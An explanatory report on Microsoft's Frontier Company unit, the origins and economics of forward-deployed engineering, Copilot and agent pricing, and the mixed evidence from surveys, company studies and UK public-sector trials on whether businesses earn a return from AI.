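# Microsoft Frontier Company: Microsoft's $2.5 billion unit for putting AI to work inside large companies

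## How Microsoft sells AI to companies, and what forward-deployed engineers do

On 2 July 2026 Microsoft announced Microsoft Frontier Company, a business unit whose engineers and industry specialists work inside customers' organisations to design, build and run AI systems. It has about 6,000 people and $2.5 billion in funding. The unit is part of Microsoft's commercial business, which sells to companies and other organisations, and is not a separate legal entity despite its name.

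### Products and prices

Judson Althoff runs the commercial business, which covers everything from product strategy to sales, services and support. Four of its products are common in AI projects. Azure lets customers rent machines in Microsoft's data centres to run programs and store data. Fabric is a set of tools for combining and analysing a company's data. Microsoft Foundry gives developers access to AI models from several makers and tools for building agents with them. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams that drafts documents, summarises email threads and recaps meetings.

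An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with several steps. When a user asks about an unpaid invoice, a chat assistant replies with text, while an agent can look up the invoice, check it against the order and write to the supplier. Microsoft's examples include submitting expense reports, updating customer records and opening IT help desk tickets. Copilot Cowork is Microsoft's own agent for long office tasks. *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a sales manager who gives Cowork a list of stalled deals and gets back a ranking of those most at risk, with the neglected follow-up for each.

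Microsoft charges for the assistant by the seat and for the agent by consumption. A seat is a licence for one user at a fixed monthly price. Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* lists the Microsoft 365 Copilot add-on at $30 per user per month, paid yearly. Consumption billing charges for the amount of computing or AI use, regardless of the number of users. Microsoft bills Cowork in Copilot Credits, which cost one cent each on pay-as-you-go terms. The number of credits a task uses depends on which AI model does the work, how much material it has to find, how many tools it uses and how long it runs.

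That makes the cost of a task hard to know in advance. NPI Financial (2026), an adviser on software purchasing, reports the illustrative ranges in Microsoft's June 2026 guide: 70 to 200 credits for a light task such as a weekly status draft, 400 to 600 for a briefing before a customer meeting, and more than 1,500 for an analysis of six months of product data. For a company with 1,000 users the two methods work out like this:

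- Seats: 1,000 users × $30 × 12 months = $360,000 a year, however little they use Copilot.
- Consumption: 1,000 users × 10 tasks a month × 500 credits × $0.01 × 12 months = $600,000 a year, and half of that if they hand over half as many tasks.

Cowork users also need the seat, so this company would pay both sums. Two heavy tasks cost as much as a seat for one month. Administrators must turn Cowork on before anyone can use it, and they can cap spending by user, by group or for the whole company.

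A customer needs at most one seat per employee, which limits how many Microsoft can sell. Neowin's *Microsoft debuts $99/month "E7" tier for Microsoft 365 Enterprise* puts the number of commercial Microsoft 365 users at about 450 million and describes the market as saturated. That leaves Microsoft to sell more expensive bundles, such as the $99 one, or charge for use. An agent that runs all day adds to the bill without adding a user. Credits bought as needed also count towards a customer's Azure consumption commitment, the amount a large customer has promised to spend on Azure, so a company that is behind on its commitment has a reason to find work for agents.

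Employees can start using a chat assistant as soon as they have a licence, but an agent that handles a company's orders or insurance claims needs access to the company's records, permission to act on them, and someone who knows how staff handle unusual cases. Many customers outside the technology industry do not employ people who can build such an agent, and forward-deployed engineering is one way to supply them.

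### How Palantir developed the role

A forward-deployed engineer (FDE) is a vendor's engineer who works inside a customer's organisation to build and run systems there. The role comes from Palantir, an American company that started in 2003 with software for counter-terrorism analysts in the intelligence agencies. The title sounds military, and early Palantir employees did often work at forward operating bases and on ships, according to Fourth Age's *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* Fourth Age, a consulting firm that depends on Palantir projects for its business, dates the title to about two decades ago. *Forward-deployed Job Titles* (Hollands, 2026) dates it to 2011 and says Palantir gave a grander name to its solutions and integration engineers, whose jobs have low status in most software firms.

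Nabeel Qureshi describes the method in *Reflections on Palantir*, on his site nabeelqu.co. He worked at Palantir for eight years and still owned its shares when he wrote the piece. Palantir had two kinds of engineer. FDEs went to the customer and built whatever solved that customer's problem, quickly and often untidily. Product engineers stayed at headquarters and turned what the FDEs kept building by hand into general tools. For example, when FDEs at one site after another had to pull data out of the same business systems, the product engineers wrote a tool to do it. Over several years these tools grew into Palantir's main commercial product, Foundry, which is unrelated to Microsoft's Foundry.

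Qureshi's first customer was Airbus. He moved to Toulouse for a year and spent four days a week in the factory. The chief executive's most pressing problem was raising production of the A350 airliner. The team gathered work orders, missing parts and quality defects from separate systems into a single program, where workers could tick off jobs and look up how colleagues had fixed similar defects. Qureshi writes that the software helped Airbus quadruple the pace of manufacturing, but he does not estimate how much of the increase came from the software rather than from everything else Airbus was doing.

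All this was expensive, and Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), the prospectus for its stock market listing, shows how expensive. Palantir usually began with a pilot, a small trial of a system before a decision to use it widely, and generally paid for the pilot itself. It then sorted its customers into three phases by what they brought in. "Acquire" customers had paid less than $100,000 in the year. "Expand" customers had paid more than that but still cost more than they earned, and "Scale" customers earned more than they cost. The measure was contribution margin:

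contribution margin = (revenue − cost of revenue − sales and marketing costs) ÷ revenue

with pay in the form of shares left out of the costs.

| Phase at the end of 2019 | Revenue in 2019 | Contribution in 2019 | Same customers, first half of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | $0.6 million | loss of $65.4 million | revenue of $18.8 million, loss of $13.9 million |
| Expand | $176.3 million | margin of −43% | margin of 35% |
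| Scale | $565.7 million | margin of 55% | margin of 68% |

The 2019 margins for Expand and Scale prove little, because Palantir sorted customers into those phases by whether the margin was negative or positive. The last column is better evidence because it shows that customers who lost Palantir money in one year made it money in the next six months. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, since a group picked for a bad year tends to look better afterwards. But Palantir also reported that the average time to install its software and start work with a customer had fallen more than fivefold in a year, to 14 days, and said that using fewer engineers per installation was a main reason its results improved.

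Investors had reason to doubt Palantir at the time. The company was 17 years old and had lost $579.6 million in 2019. Quartz objected that its products seemed to need heavy customisation and that adding front-line engineers is very expensive. But Palantir has since grown quickly, and Fortune (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $1.94 billion, up 93% from a year earlier. Its success does not show that the method will work for other companies, which may send engineers to customers without doing the slower work of turning what those engineers build into a product.

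Job advertisements for forward-deployed engineers rose from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 in April 2026, according to figures from the job site Indeed, reported by Business Insider and cited in Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have started ventures like Microsoft's. In *Microsoft's next big bet isn't on a model* (Estrada and Herrera, 2026), Shan Sinha, a former Microsoft employee who now runs a start-up, compares the rush to the dot-com boom, when firms hired people to build their customers' websites.

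### An engineer's week

In Qureshi's time an FDE normally spent three or four days a week in the customer's offices, in a team of four or five. He described the weekly routine in a 2025 podcast excerpted by Lenny Distilled. On Monday the engineer meets the people who do the work and that night builds a first version of something they need. On Tuesday one of them tries it, and the engineer changes it that evening. A team could complete four or five such rounds in a week. This speed also helped build trust, because customers who were used to contractors taking years saw something usable within a week or two.

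Engineers spent much of the week getting access to data, cleaning it, and putting it where other people could use it. The formats were a nuisance, but office politics could be worse, because some departments owed their status to being the only ones with certain records. Qureshi recalls pilots of 8 to 12 weeks in which the team spent nearly all their time getting permission to see the data and the final week rushing to build something to show.

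The customer has to supply people too. For a Palantir pilot, according to a guide on one of Microsoft's websites, these are an executive sponsor, a business lead, a technical lead and four to eight ordinary users. Palantir's staff first load and organise the data with the customer, and then the users try out prototypes. In the last phase, Palantir and the customer adjust the system to working conditions, measure the results and train more people.

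The job now involves less travel and more AI. According to Palantir's current advertisement for the role in London, it involves 25% to 50% travel, depending on the team. Engineers are expected to design systems, build applications and workflows around language models for one customer, and deal with everyone from daily users to executives. The same people stay with a project from the first conversation until the product is in use.

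### Software sales, consulting and support

A software company usually sells a standard product and leaves the customer to work out how to use it. The company is paid even if the product sits unused, at least until renewal. After the sale, customer support engineers fix faults and explain features, but they work with the product as it is. A forward-deployed engineer starts with a problem in the customer's business, such as late aircraft, and may write new software where the product falls short.

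FDEs are much harder to distinguish from consultants, who also spend months in their clients' offices. Fourth Age argues that a strategy consultant presents a plan and an IT consultant builds what someone else has planned, whereas an FDE is responsible for the result and changes the plan along the way. Good consultants would say they do this too. The Stack treats the new title as a successful rebranding of "professional services", the industry's old name for paid help with installation. Consulting firms have also adopted the title. Deloitte's *Palantir Forward Deployed Engineer* is a job advertisement for someone to build on Palantir's software at Deloitte's clients.

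A firmer difference is how the employer makes money. A consulting firm sells its people's time, so it loses revenue when a client needs fewer consultants. A software vendor wants the customer to need fewer engineers and keep paying for the product. Qureshi compares gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product or service. Palantir's was 80% in 2023, against 32% at the consulting firm Accenture. The vendor's engineer also has an interest in promoting the vendor's products that an independent adviser may not have, since the system the engineer builds will almost certainly run on them.

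### The service groups Microsoft already had

Microsoft had been sending its own staff to customers long before July 2026. The largest group was Industry Solutions Delivery, which absorbed the former Microsoft Consulting Services. GeekWire describes it as an in-house delivery arm with thousands of consultants and engineers who build and install technology inside customers' organisations. On paper, its work was already much like forward-deployed engineering. *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the 'Frontier Company'* (Foley, 2026) calls the old consulting arm Industry Solution Engineering.

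FastTrack has the more modest job of helping customers roll out Microsoft software they have bought, for instance by moving employees onto a new email system. Cloud solution architects are technical advisers who help customers decide which Azure services to use, how to arrange their systems on Azure and how to keep those systems secure. They mostly guide the customer's own developers and don't take over the development work. Foley's sources expected the Frontier Company to be largely a makeover of the consulting arm and the architects' group, and Microsoft has confirmed that most of the new unit's staff come from existing teams.

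Microsoft's own staff have never done most of this work alone. They share it with systems integrators, which are consulting firms, such as Accenture and Capgemini, that install and connect other firms' technology. A manufacturer may keep its accounts in SAP, its customer records in Salesforce and its documents in Microsoft 365, and none of those vendors is responsible for making the three work together. The integrator writes the connections, moves the old data across, tests the result and trains the staff, and often maintains the system under contract afterward. In its prospectus, Palantir harshly criticizes such projects because each extra piece of custom code is another thing that can break. Palantir was selling the alternative, but any AI agent that has to work across several of a company's systems faces the same difficulty.

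Integrators are Microsoft's partners and, to some extent, its competitors. They bring Azure and Copilot to customers Microsoft's own engineers would never reach, but they also earn fees for work those engineers could do. At the launch, Althoff named Accenture, Capgemini, EY, KPMG and PwC among the firms that would help the Frontier Company reach more customers.

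## Evidence on whether companies were earning a return on AI, 2023 to 2026

Return on investment (ROI) is the financial gain from a project, less its cost, divided by its cost:

ROI = (gain − cost) ÷ cost

A company that spends $1 million on an AI system and earns or saves $1.5 million because of it has an ROI of 50%. Very little research on AI in business measures ROI. Most researchers instead measure something easier to observe, such as the minutes a worker saves, the change in sales per employee, or an executive's opinion on whether AI has added to profit. A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

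The first good evidence came from studies of single tasks, and it was favourable. In a 2023 randomised trial, Noy and Zhang found that access to ChatGPT made people more productive at writing assignments. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found large gains among customer-support agents at a big software firm. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reviews these studies and others that found gains in legal analysis, consulting and programming. Such studies are strong evidence about the tasks they cover, but they don't show whether the employer makes more money.

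### The MIT report behind the 95% figure

*The GenAI Divide* (2025) reported that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), which is the most quoted figure on the subject. The paper came from MIT NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops technical standards for networks of AI agents. Fortune covered the finding on 18 August 2025 (Estrada, 2025), and it helped set off a fall in technology shares. Three days later, a Fortune columnist argued that investors had misread the research as a verdict on AI as a whole (*An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, 2025).

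NANDA's researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations and reviewed 300 public AI projects. They also collected 153 survey responses, according to Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who went through the report in detail. Sanders, another critic, writes that the survey responses came from people at four conferences. Estrada's article reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, and other outlets copied these larger numbers.

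For AI tools built for a particular task, whether custom-made or bought from a vendor, NANDA gives these figures:

- 60% of organisations had evaluated one.
- 20% had reached the pilot stage.
- 5% had put one into production, meaning everyday use.

NANDA counted a tool as successful if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". The researchers relied on interviews and did not check the answers against company accounts.

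The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded, as Wiblin points out. NANDA blurs this difference by applying the same number to organisations with no return, pilots with no measurable effect on profit, and "enterprise AI solutions" in general.

NANDA excluded general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT and Copilot from the figure because it judged that they mainly make individuals more productive and do little for profit. Goedecke criticises people who quote the figure as if it included them. Over 80% of organisations had explored or piloted these tools, and nearly 40% reported deploying them. Staff at more than 90% of the companies in NANDA's survey regularly used personal AI tools for work, often without the IT department's knowledge.

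The sample is too small for a precise figure. Five per cent of 52 organisations is two or three. Even if the 52 had been a random sample, which they were not, three successes would mean the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 16%. Goedecke also suspects that the 95% comes from only some of the interviews. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) says NANDA offers no data to support the figure.

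The definition of success is also strict. BigDATAwire objects that a pilot with some benefit but no sustained profit gain counts as a failure. Wiblin adds that projects had only six months to show their effect. NANDA itself reports that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, so a six-month limit would fail many projects still under way.

NANDA concluded that most tools fail because they do not learn from feedback or remember context, and it recommended agents that do. According to Wiblin, two of the four authors work on agent frameworks at MIT, one is a product manager for AI agents at Microsoft, and one founded a start-up that develops agent systems. They did not disclose these interests in the report. The few interviews behind the 95% figure are poor evidence either that AI projects fail or that a quarter of pilots succeed.

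### Outside partners and in-house teams

NANDA also compared projects by who built them, which is directly relevant to forward-deployed engineering. Tools that companies developed with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools they built themselves. The share of employees using the tools was also nearly twice as high for those built with a partner.

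These percentages seem inconsistent with the rest of the report. If partnerships succeeded 67% of the time and in-house teams 33% of the time, the overall rate would be at least 33%, but the figures for pilots and production imply 25%. Perhaps NANDA counted projects in one case and organisations in the other. One of its tables instead labels 66% and 33% as percentages of deployments, which would mean that partnerships accounted for two-thirds of the successes, not that two-thirds of partnerships succeeded. Two successes out of three would be enough to produce that figure. NANDA admits that it lacks precise data on how many projects of each kind companies started, and success rates can't be calculated without those totals.

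NANDA warns that companies that choose partners may differ from others in technical skill, buying experience and appetite for risk, so the partner may not be the cause. It had too little data to give a figure for hybrid projects, in which a customer's own team develops the tool with a vendor. Many forward-deployed projects would be hybrids.

Building software in-house has also become easier since 2025. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with AI coding agents. Nearly half of the respondents who reported the largest gains from AI said this.

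### What executives report

Larger surveys give a better idea of how many companies see any gain. Yotzov and colleagues used executive panels run by three central banks and an Australian university. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, questioned financial executives, mostly through a survey that Duke University runs with two Federal Reserve Banks. The consulting firms McKinsey and Deloitte have also surveyed managers, and The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* gives Deloitte's results.

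| Survey | Who answered | What counted as a gain | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, November 2025 to January 2026 | Higher sales per employee because of AI over the past three years | 89% reported no effect; the average gain was 0.29% | Executives chose from broad bands |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 748 financial executives, November 2025 to January 2026 | Higher labour productivity because of AI in 2025 | 1.8% by direct estimate; about 0.4% to 0.8%, depending on the sector, from revenue and staff numbers | Executives had to judge how much AI had contributed |
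| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Any contribution to operating profit | 37% reported one; 6% reported a significant effect of at least 5% | Opinions, collected by a firm that advises on AI |
| Deloitte | 3,235 directors and senior executives, 2026 report | Any gain in productivity or revenue | 66% reported higher productivity, 20% higher revenue | No size for the gains; Deloitte also sells AI services |

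Yotzov and colleagues took the most care over their sample. Staff at the Atlanta Federal Reserve checked the identity of the American respondents, who received no payment, and the US and UK panels' answers on sales and employment have matched national statistics for a decade. The average of 0.29% is still a rough estimate, because executives picked one of five bands and the researchers assigned 7.5% up or down to a large change, 2.5% up or down to a small one, and zero to none. An executive whose firm had gained half a per cent could reasonably have ticked either "small" or "none". The average also includes firms that did not use AI. If all the gain arose in the 69% that did, their average gain was about 0.4%.

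Baslandze and colleagues asked executives how much AI had raised labour productivity, and the average answer was 1.8%. They also asked how AI had changed revenue and staff numbers, and calculated a much smaller gain from those answers. They think the difference probably reflects revenue that has yet to arrive, but the survey cannot rule out that executives overestimate AI's effect.

Neither of these surveys mainly covers the large companies that hire Microsoft's engineers. The median firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues had 118 employees and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. McKinsey's respondents are closer to Microsoft's market, since 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. That may partly explain why 37% of McKinsey's respondents reported some effect on profit, while only about one in ten executives in the four-country survey reported any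 effect on productivity. McKinsey also counted any positive contribution, however small.

The share of McKinsey's respondents who said AI had contributed to profit was about the same as a year earlier, when McKinsey (2025) surveyed 1,993 people. Over the same year, the share whose organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%, and the share of large organisations scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

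Knowledge at Wharton's *How Are Companies Using Gen AI in 2025* (2025) describes more positive results from a survey of over 800 senior leaders at American companies with more than 1,000 employees. It reports that 82% of them used AI at least weekly and that leaders were starting to see financial gains. Wharton's researchers ran the survey with GBK Collective, a marketing consultancy. Like the other surveys, it relies on leaders' judgments of projects they may have approved.

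On average, executives forecast larger gains than they have seen so far. Executives in the four-country survey predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4% over three years, and the Americans among them predicted about 2.3%, although 60% of all the firms expected no effect. Baslandze and colleagues' respondents expected 3.0% in 2026 alone. The same panels have forecast their own sales and hiring accurately in the past, which makes these forecasts more credible. Forecasts about AI have been less accurate so far. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

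### Company accounts and payrolls

Researchers who use company accounts don't have to rely on managers' assessments of their own projects, but they have a harder time telling what AI caused. More productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, as Yotzov and colleagues found in the UK, so a simple comparison of adopters with other firms would overstate AI's effect by including an advantage the adopters already had.

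Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues try to get round this in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a study of more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the US. They matched each European firm with American firms of the same sector and size and with similar investment, innovation, financing and management, and used the American firms' rate of AI adoption to estimate the European firm's exposure to AI. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, they argue that American adoption reflects the technology itself and not conditions in Europe. They estimate that AI raised labour productivity by 4%, with no loss of jobs.

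This is the strongest favourable company-level result, about ten times the gain per AI-using firm implied by the four-country survey. Executives may be missing gains that build up gradually. But the method could also pick up something other than AI, such as a rise in an industry's demand on both sides of the Atlantic that also encouraged firms to buy AI. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the 4% productivity gain to capital deepening, meaning that firms had more equipment, software and other capital per worker. The gain is not a 4% return, because the productivity figure does not subtract what firms paid for that capital.

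The European Central Bank found that euro-area firms using AI tended to have higher productivity and faster growth in turnover, especially if they used it intensively. About 70% of firms used AI to some extent, but only 7% described their use as significant. The associations with productivity and turnover don't show that AI caused the gains, because a growing company may have more money to spend on AI.

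Large American companies show a less consistent pattern. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, a July 2026 paper, compares revenue per employee at different levels of AI adoption from 2016 to 2025 and finds that it is not uniformly higher at companies with deeper adoption. The researchers suggest that gains may not have reached company results yet, or that outside the technology sector AI appeals more to firms with less productive staff. Revenue per employee is also a crude measure, because a company can raise profit by cutting costs while its revenue stays the same.

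The most negative finding comes from a study of banks. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) links company filings to Federal Reserve data for 809 American financial institutions. It compares banks that adopted generative AI with a weighted mix of other banks whose earlier results had followed a similar path, a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. After adoption, return on equity (profit divided by shareholders' capital) fell by 4.28 percentage points. For a bank earning 12% on its equity, that would mean losing more than a third of its profit. The paper attributes the drop to the early cost of chips, specialists and cloud computing, and its placebo tests found no false effects. But the drop looks too large for AI spending alone to explain, and another problem may have hit the adopting banks at around the same time.

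Yotzov and colleagues cite two studies of wages and jobs that reached different results. Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment in Denmark as of 2024, for individual workers or whole workplaces. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the American payroll company ADP to estimate that generative AI had cut the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by 16% in the occupations most exposed to it. If that estimate is right, some employers are spending less on junior staff, but payroll records don't cover profit, so they can't show whether those employers gained overall after paying for the AI.

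*How Organizations Use AI* (August 2026) draws on more detailed records of AI use, taken from administrative data for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. It concludes that rapid adoption does not necessarily mean an immediate change in productivity. The data cover only that product and do not measure the companies' output, so they cannot show whether the spending paid off.

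### Microsoft 365 Copilot in government

Public bodies have published more detail about Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, than most companies have. The three most useful evaluations are British. The UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* covered 12 organisations. Two of those organisations also published their own evaluations, the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), so the three are not fully independent.

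| Trial | Licences | Dates | Comparison with non-users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 government organisations | 20,000 | September to December 2024 | None | 26 minutes saved per person per day |
| Business and Trade | 1,000 | October to December 2024 | Six colleagues interviewed, five observed doing set tasks | Small time savings on most tasks; no evidence of higher productivity |
| Work and Pensions | 3,549 | October 2024 to March 2025 | Survey of 2,535 staff | 19 minutes saved per day |

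In the largest trial, 82% of users did not want to go back to working without Copilot, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*. At the Department for Business and Trade, 72% were satisfied or very satisfied, and neurodiverse staff were significantly more satisfied than others. But the 26 minutes saved is users' own estimate, and people are not good at estimating how long a task would have taken without it.

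The Department for Business and Trade used a stricter method. For one week in November 2024, licence holders kept a diary of every task they did with Copilot, recording how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If someone threw away Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as lost. Written work still showed the largest savings, but scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot. Slides took about seven minutes less to make but then needed corrections because their quality was worse, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

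The finding of no evidence of improved productivity, which press coverage emphasized, is weaker than it sounds, because part of the evidence was that six colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in those who had it. Only 32% of licence holders returned a diary, and about 70% of the licences had gone to volunteers. The evaluators could easily have missed a modest improvement.

The Department for Work and Pensions had the best comparison. It surveyed 1,716 users and a larger group of non-users in similar grades and parts of the department, and adjusted statistically for differences between them, including how keen they were on AI. But it did not assign licences at random or measure anything before the trial, and staff estimated their own time savings. The trial covered central office staff but not Jobcentres. The 19-minute saving appears to be an average across eight kinds of task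 rather than a daily total, because the department gives larger savings for searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes).

Microsoft's *AI Data Drop* cites the 20,000-person trial as proof of "measurable ROI, fast", and converts the time saved into the equivalent of 1,130 full-time staff. That is roughly what 26 minutes a day comes to across 20,000 people. At the list price of $360 a year for a Copilot seat, with 220 working days and a staff cost of $30 an hour, the sum for one user would be:

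- Time saved: 26 minutes × 220 days = about 95 hours a year.
- Value of that time: 95 hours × $30 = about $2,850.
- ROI: ($2,850 − $360) ÷ $360 = about 690%.

Training and administration would lower this somewhat, but saving just over three minutes a day would be enough to cover the cost of the seat. This assumes that every hour saved is worth an hour's pay to the employer. If the saved time neither raises output nor lowers spending, the gain is zero and the ROI is −100%. None of the three trials measured which case is closer to the truth.

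The British trials also tested the Copilot of late 2024 and early 2025, when it was mostly a tool for drafting and summarising, so they provide little evidence about agents that handle a whole process. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency had similar problems with the method of its own trial, in which participants volunteered and agencies started at different stages.

Large organizations have kept buying AI despite weak evidence of a return. *Microsoft rolls out Copilot AI tools to over half a million NHS England staff* (Hale, 2026) reports that NHS England decided in June 2026 to extend Copilot to 505,000 people after a pilot with 30,000. The decision suggests confidence in the product, but the promised benefits of lower costs and more time for care have yet to be shown.

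### How common the gains are, how large and where

Surveys from around the time Microsoft launched the Frontier Company in July 2026 differ widely on how many companies had gained from AI. Only about one in ten executives in the four-country survey reported any effect on productivity, while 66% of Deloitte's respondents reported higher productivity. The financial results were closer, with 20% of Deloitte's respondents reporting higher revenue and 37% of McKinsey's reporting a contribution to profit. Only around 6% of McKinsey's respondents reported a big effect on profit. The four-country figure is the best guide to ordinary firms, while McKinsey's is more informative about large ones. Many more people reported that AI helped them personally, and there is little reason to doubt that it did, even if they were wrong about how many minutes it saved.

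The average firm has probably gained less than 1% in sales per employee from AI so far. Aldasoro and colleagues' 4% estimate is a serious reason to think firms using AI have done better, but it needs confirmation from other data. The bank study is too extreme to be strong evidence against this.

Gains are larger where most work is done on a computer. British information and communications firms reported an average gain of 0.8% over three years, and professional and scientific firms 0.5%. In the US, finance and other high-skill services gained about 0.8% in 2025 alone, twice as much as manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Within companies, McKinsey's respondents most often reported lower costs in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing, and higher revenue in marketing and sales. NANDA's interviewees described saving $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing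 contracts for customer service and document processing. These are individual success stories, but savings from cancelled contracts are easier to verify than time saved on tasks such as email.

Baslandze and colleagues found that productivity gains were more closely associated with firms' efforts to improve products and reach customers than with cost-cutting. That is encouraging for a vendor offering to rebuild a customer's business around AI. It is much less certain that the vendor's engineers improve the chances of success, because the only direct comparison is NANDA's, and its numbers are inconsistent.

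## Why time saved by AI often fails to become profit

Many employees say AI saves them time, while most employers report little or no effect on profit. There are five main explanations, and several can be true of the same company:

- Staff do not use the freed time to produce more, and the employer does not spend less.
- One task gets faster, but the work then waits for the next person in the process.
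- The AI system cannot easily reach the company's data, which sits in old or separate software.
- Firms have to reorganise before they gain, so the profit arrives long after the spending.
- The models still make too many mistakes to work without someone checking them.

### The 43 minutes a day at NHS England

On 29 July 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that a trial at NHS England had shown Copilot saving employees an average of 43 minutes a day. The transcript from Microsoft (2026) has him citing this as the background to the rollout to 505,000 staff. With 220 working days and an assumed staff cost of $40 an hour, the sum for one employee is:

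- Time saved: 43 minutes × 220 days = about 158 hours a year.
- Value of that time: 158 hours × $40 = about $6,300.
- Licence at the list price: $30 × 12 months = $360.
- ROI: ($6,300 − $360) ÷ $360 = 1,650%.

The NHS probably pays less than the list price. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* values the deal at roughly £120 million, or about £238 per employee, and the annual price is lower if that sum covers more than one year.

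The 43-minute figure is much less certain than the price. It is based on participants' own estimates of the time they saved, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025). In a UK Government press release, the head of Microsoft in the UK and Ireland called it "a reported 43 minutes". NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* gives it as the time Copilot "could save". Nadella left out these qualifications. Civil servants who tried the same product estimated that they saved 26 minutes. The difference may come from the kind of work they do or from the difficulty of estimating time saved.

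The NHS projections also need care. The trial's results included a forecast that a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month. At 43 minutes per person per day, roughly 27,000 people would save that much, which is close to the 30,000 in the trial. At the same rate, 505,000 people would save over seven million hours a month. The trial's figure of five weeks saved per person per year is correct only if staff take no holidays.

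Even if the average is right, the $6,300 is the value of time and not money the employer has received. Several more things have to happen first. The saving has to be what remains after staff have written their instructions to Copilot and corrected its output. The minutes have to come in blocks long enough to use, and staff have to spend them on work the employer needs. That work then has to bring in income or replace something the employer pays for, such as overtime or agency staff. The shares in this table are invented, to show how quickly the value can shrink:

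| Step | Share that survives | Value left per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved, as reported | – | $6,300 |
| Real saving after corrections | one half | $3,150 |
| Time spent on work the employer needs | one half | $1,575 |
| Extra income or lower spending | one quarter | $394 |

On these assumptions, the ROI falls from 1,650% to about 9%, before any spending on training. Because the licence is cheap, the employer breaks even if about 6% of the reported value reaches the accounts. Much more value would have to reach the accounts to cover the cost of a custom-built agent that takes a team of engineers several months.

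Turning saved time into money depends on managers. Quartz (2026) reports that the uses NHS England has in mind include drafting clinicians' letters, preparing minutes and helping ward clerks with patient discharge. Finishing letters sooner doesn't change a medical secretary's salary, so the hospital gains financially only if someone reduces her hours or gives her more work. In a business with customers waiting, an extra hour could be worth more than $40 because it could bring in sales. The NHS could also benefit in ways that accounts don't record, for instance if doctors spend longer with each patient. The missing profit is therefore weak evidence that the time was wasted, but a company that bought AI to improve its finances still hasn't done so.

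### Work that waits for the next person

Software development offers the best evidence on bottlenecks. Developers adopted AI early, and GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many store their code, keeps a dated record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers using public GitHub data and Microsoft's internal records of AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed afterwards.

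The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code, to agents that work on their own until a task is finished. For developers using all of them, the estimated output compared with no AI was:

- 17.3 times as many lines of code.
- 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes. This is the study's figure of a 180% rise in coding activity.
- 1.5 times as many projects.
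- 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions of a program, a rise of 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains at the later stages, such as reviewing code and getting a product ready to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and anything below 1 means that they mostly need each other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows what 0.25 implies:

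output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the code that AI helps produce and H is the human effort at the next stage, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling A alone raises output by 21%, while doubling both A and H doubles output. Even making A infinite raises output by only 26% if H stays at 1.

Releasing a product does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

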